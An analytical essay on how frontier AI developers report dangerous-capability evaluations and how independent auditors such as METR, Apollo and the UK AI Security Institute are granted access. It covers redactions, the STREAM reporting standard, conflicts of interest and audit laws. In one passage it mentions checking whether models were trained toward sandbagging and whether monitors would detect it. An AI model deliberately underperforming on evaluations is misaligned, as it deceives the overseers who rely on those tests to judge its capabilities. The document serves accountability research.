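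A report can also omit the uncertainty behind a conclusion. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

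METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. That is less than two, so the public statement wasn't false on this measure. But a reader would have taken it to mean that the factor was safely below two, when Anthropic itself thought it might be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

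METR then published its own estimate of a slightly different quantity, the speed at which Anthropic's models were improving. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's figure as roughly twice the earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. That interval is too wide to establish whether the speed-up is above or below two. If a threshold is in the middle of the plausible range, a report should say that the evidence doesn't settle which side the company is on.

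### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how developers report chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard asks a report to cover six subjects:

- **Relevance to a threat:** which threat the test concerns, which results would rule a capability in or out, and an example question with a response.
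- **Construction and scoring:** how many questions there are and of what type, how the developer made and checked the grading criteria, and how far human graders agreed. If a model did the grading, the report should state whether anyone compared it with human graders or other automatic ones.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to draw out the model's best performance.
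- **Performance:** representative scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** who the human participants were, how the developer recruited them and drew out their best performance, and how their test differed from the model's. A report without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.
- **Interpretation:** how the evidence leads to the conclusion, what would have falsified it, how the developer expects scores to change soon, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

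These items cover most of the gaps that critics found in 2025. They would also have helped with more recent reports. For example, xAI's model card for Grok 4.6 omits some of the simplest items, which makes the model's virology score hard to compare with others.

The standard measures how well a developer describes a test, not how good the test is. A developer could satisfy every item while describing a weak harness and a poor answer key, but the description would give readers a chance to notice those flaws.

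### The case for secrecy and its cost

Developers have good reasons to withhold some test content. A detailed question about a dangerous pathogen, with an expert's answer, might help an attacker. Publishing the question also lets it into training data, which spoils it for later tests. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let developers leave out hazardous details if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

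When test questions are kept private, outside readers can't look for errors in the answer key or judge whether the questions resemble real work. They have to trust the developer or the independent body. A statement from someone who has seen the questions helps, but only to the extent that this person is competent and free to object.

However, the danger of the content doesn't justify every omission. An attacker learns nothing useful from the number of questions, the number of runs, the model version or the rate of agreement between graders. Developers can also publish a harmless example and report how often reviewers found mistakes in the answer key.

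Secrecy for commercial reasons is harder to separate from secrecy for safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose where redactions affected them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration would help other companies speed up too, increasing the risk that worried METR. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

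McCandlish's argument is plausible, but it would justify hiding almost any evidence about how AI research accelerates. It is also convenient for a company with competitors. An independent body could test the argument by reading the redacted passages and judging whether each needed to be secret.

The absence of redactions in a report doesn't necessarily mean that the audit was freer. Another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had none, although Anthropic could have redacted any part of it or vetoed its publication. But the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so they had much less to reveal. A right of veto also creates a selection effect, because readers see only the reviews that the company allowed.

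### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest, but it does accept access to models and free use of them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026, of which 12 involved the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can test because their weights are public. An auditor that offends a company with closed models may lose access to its next model.

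In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive this access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

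According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but it still has a reason not to upset a partner. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

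OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because evaluators get selected resources instead of the access an employee has. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, a big improvement on the three days it had to test Astra. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined.

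These first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, so they won't directly show whether a model has a dangerous capability. They could still help by showing whether training gave models reasons to sandbag, or whether OpenAI's monitors would detect sandbagging.

Embedded evaluators will also learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Even if OpenAI is right, its staff may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

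The UK AI Security Institute, a government auditor, doesn't need developers' money, but it does need access to their models, which it gets under voluntary agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes reports that in September the White House asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US officials had tested them. Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving any organisation outside the United States access. By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The minister was confident this would continue, but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

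### Audit duties in law

As of December 2026, the embedded evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. So is the accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September, which commits them to using outside auditors. Laws have so far focused on developers' written safety frameworks. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give their framework to the EU's AI Office.

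A law of this kind is only as demanding as the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Many commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard to prove that a company has broken them. The scores measure what companies had promised on paper, and a company may do more or less than that. Several frameworks have changed since.

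An Illinois law requires annual audits from 2028. If the auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its framework, they can tell whether it ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. To find out whether those tests would detect a dangerous capability, they would also need permission to run the tests on models known to have it.
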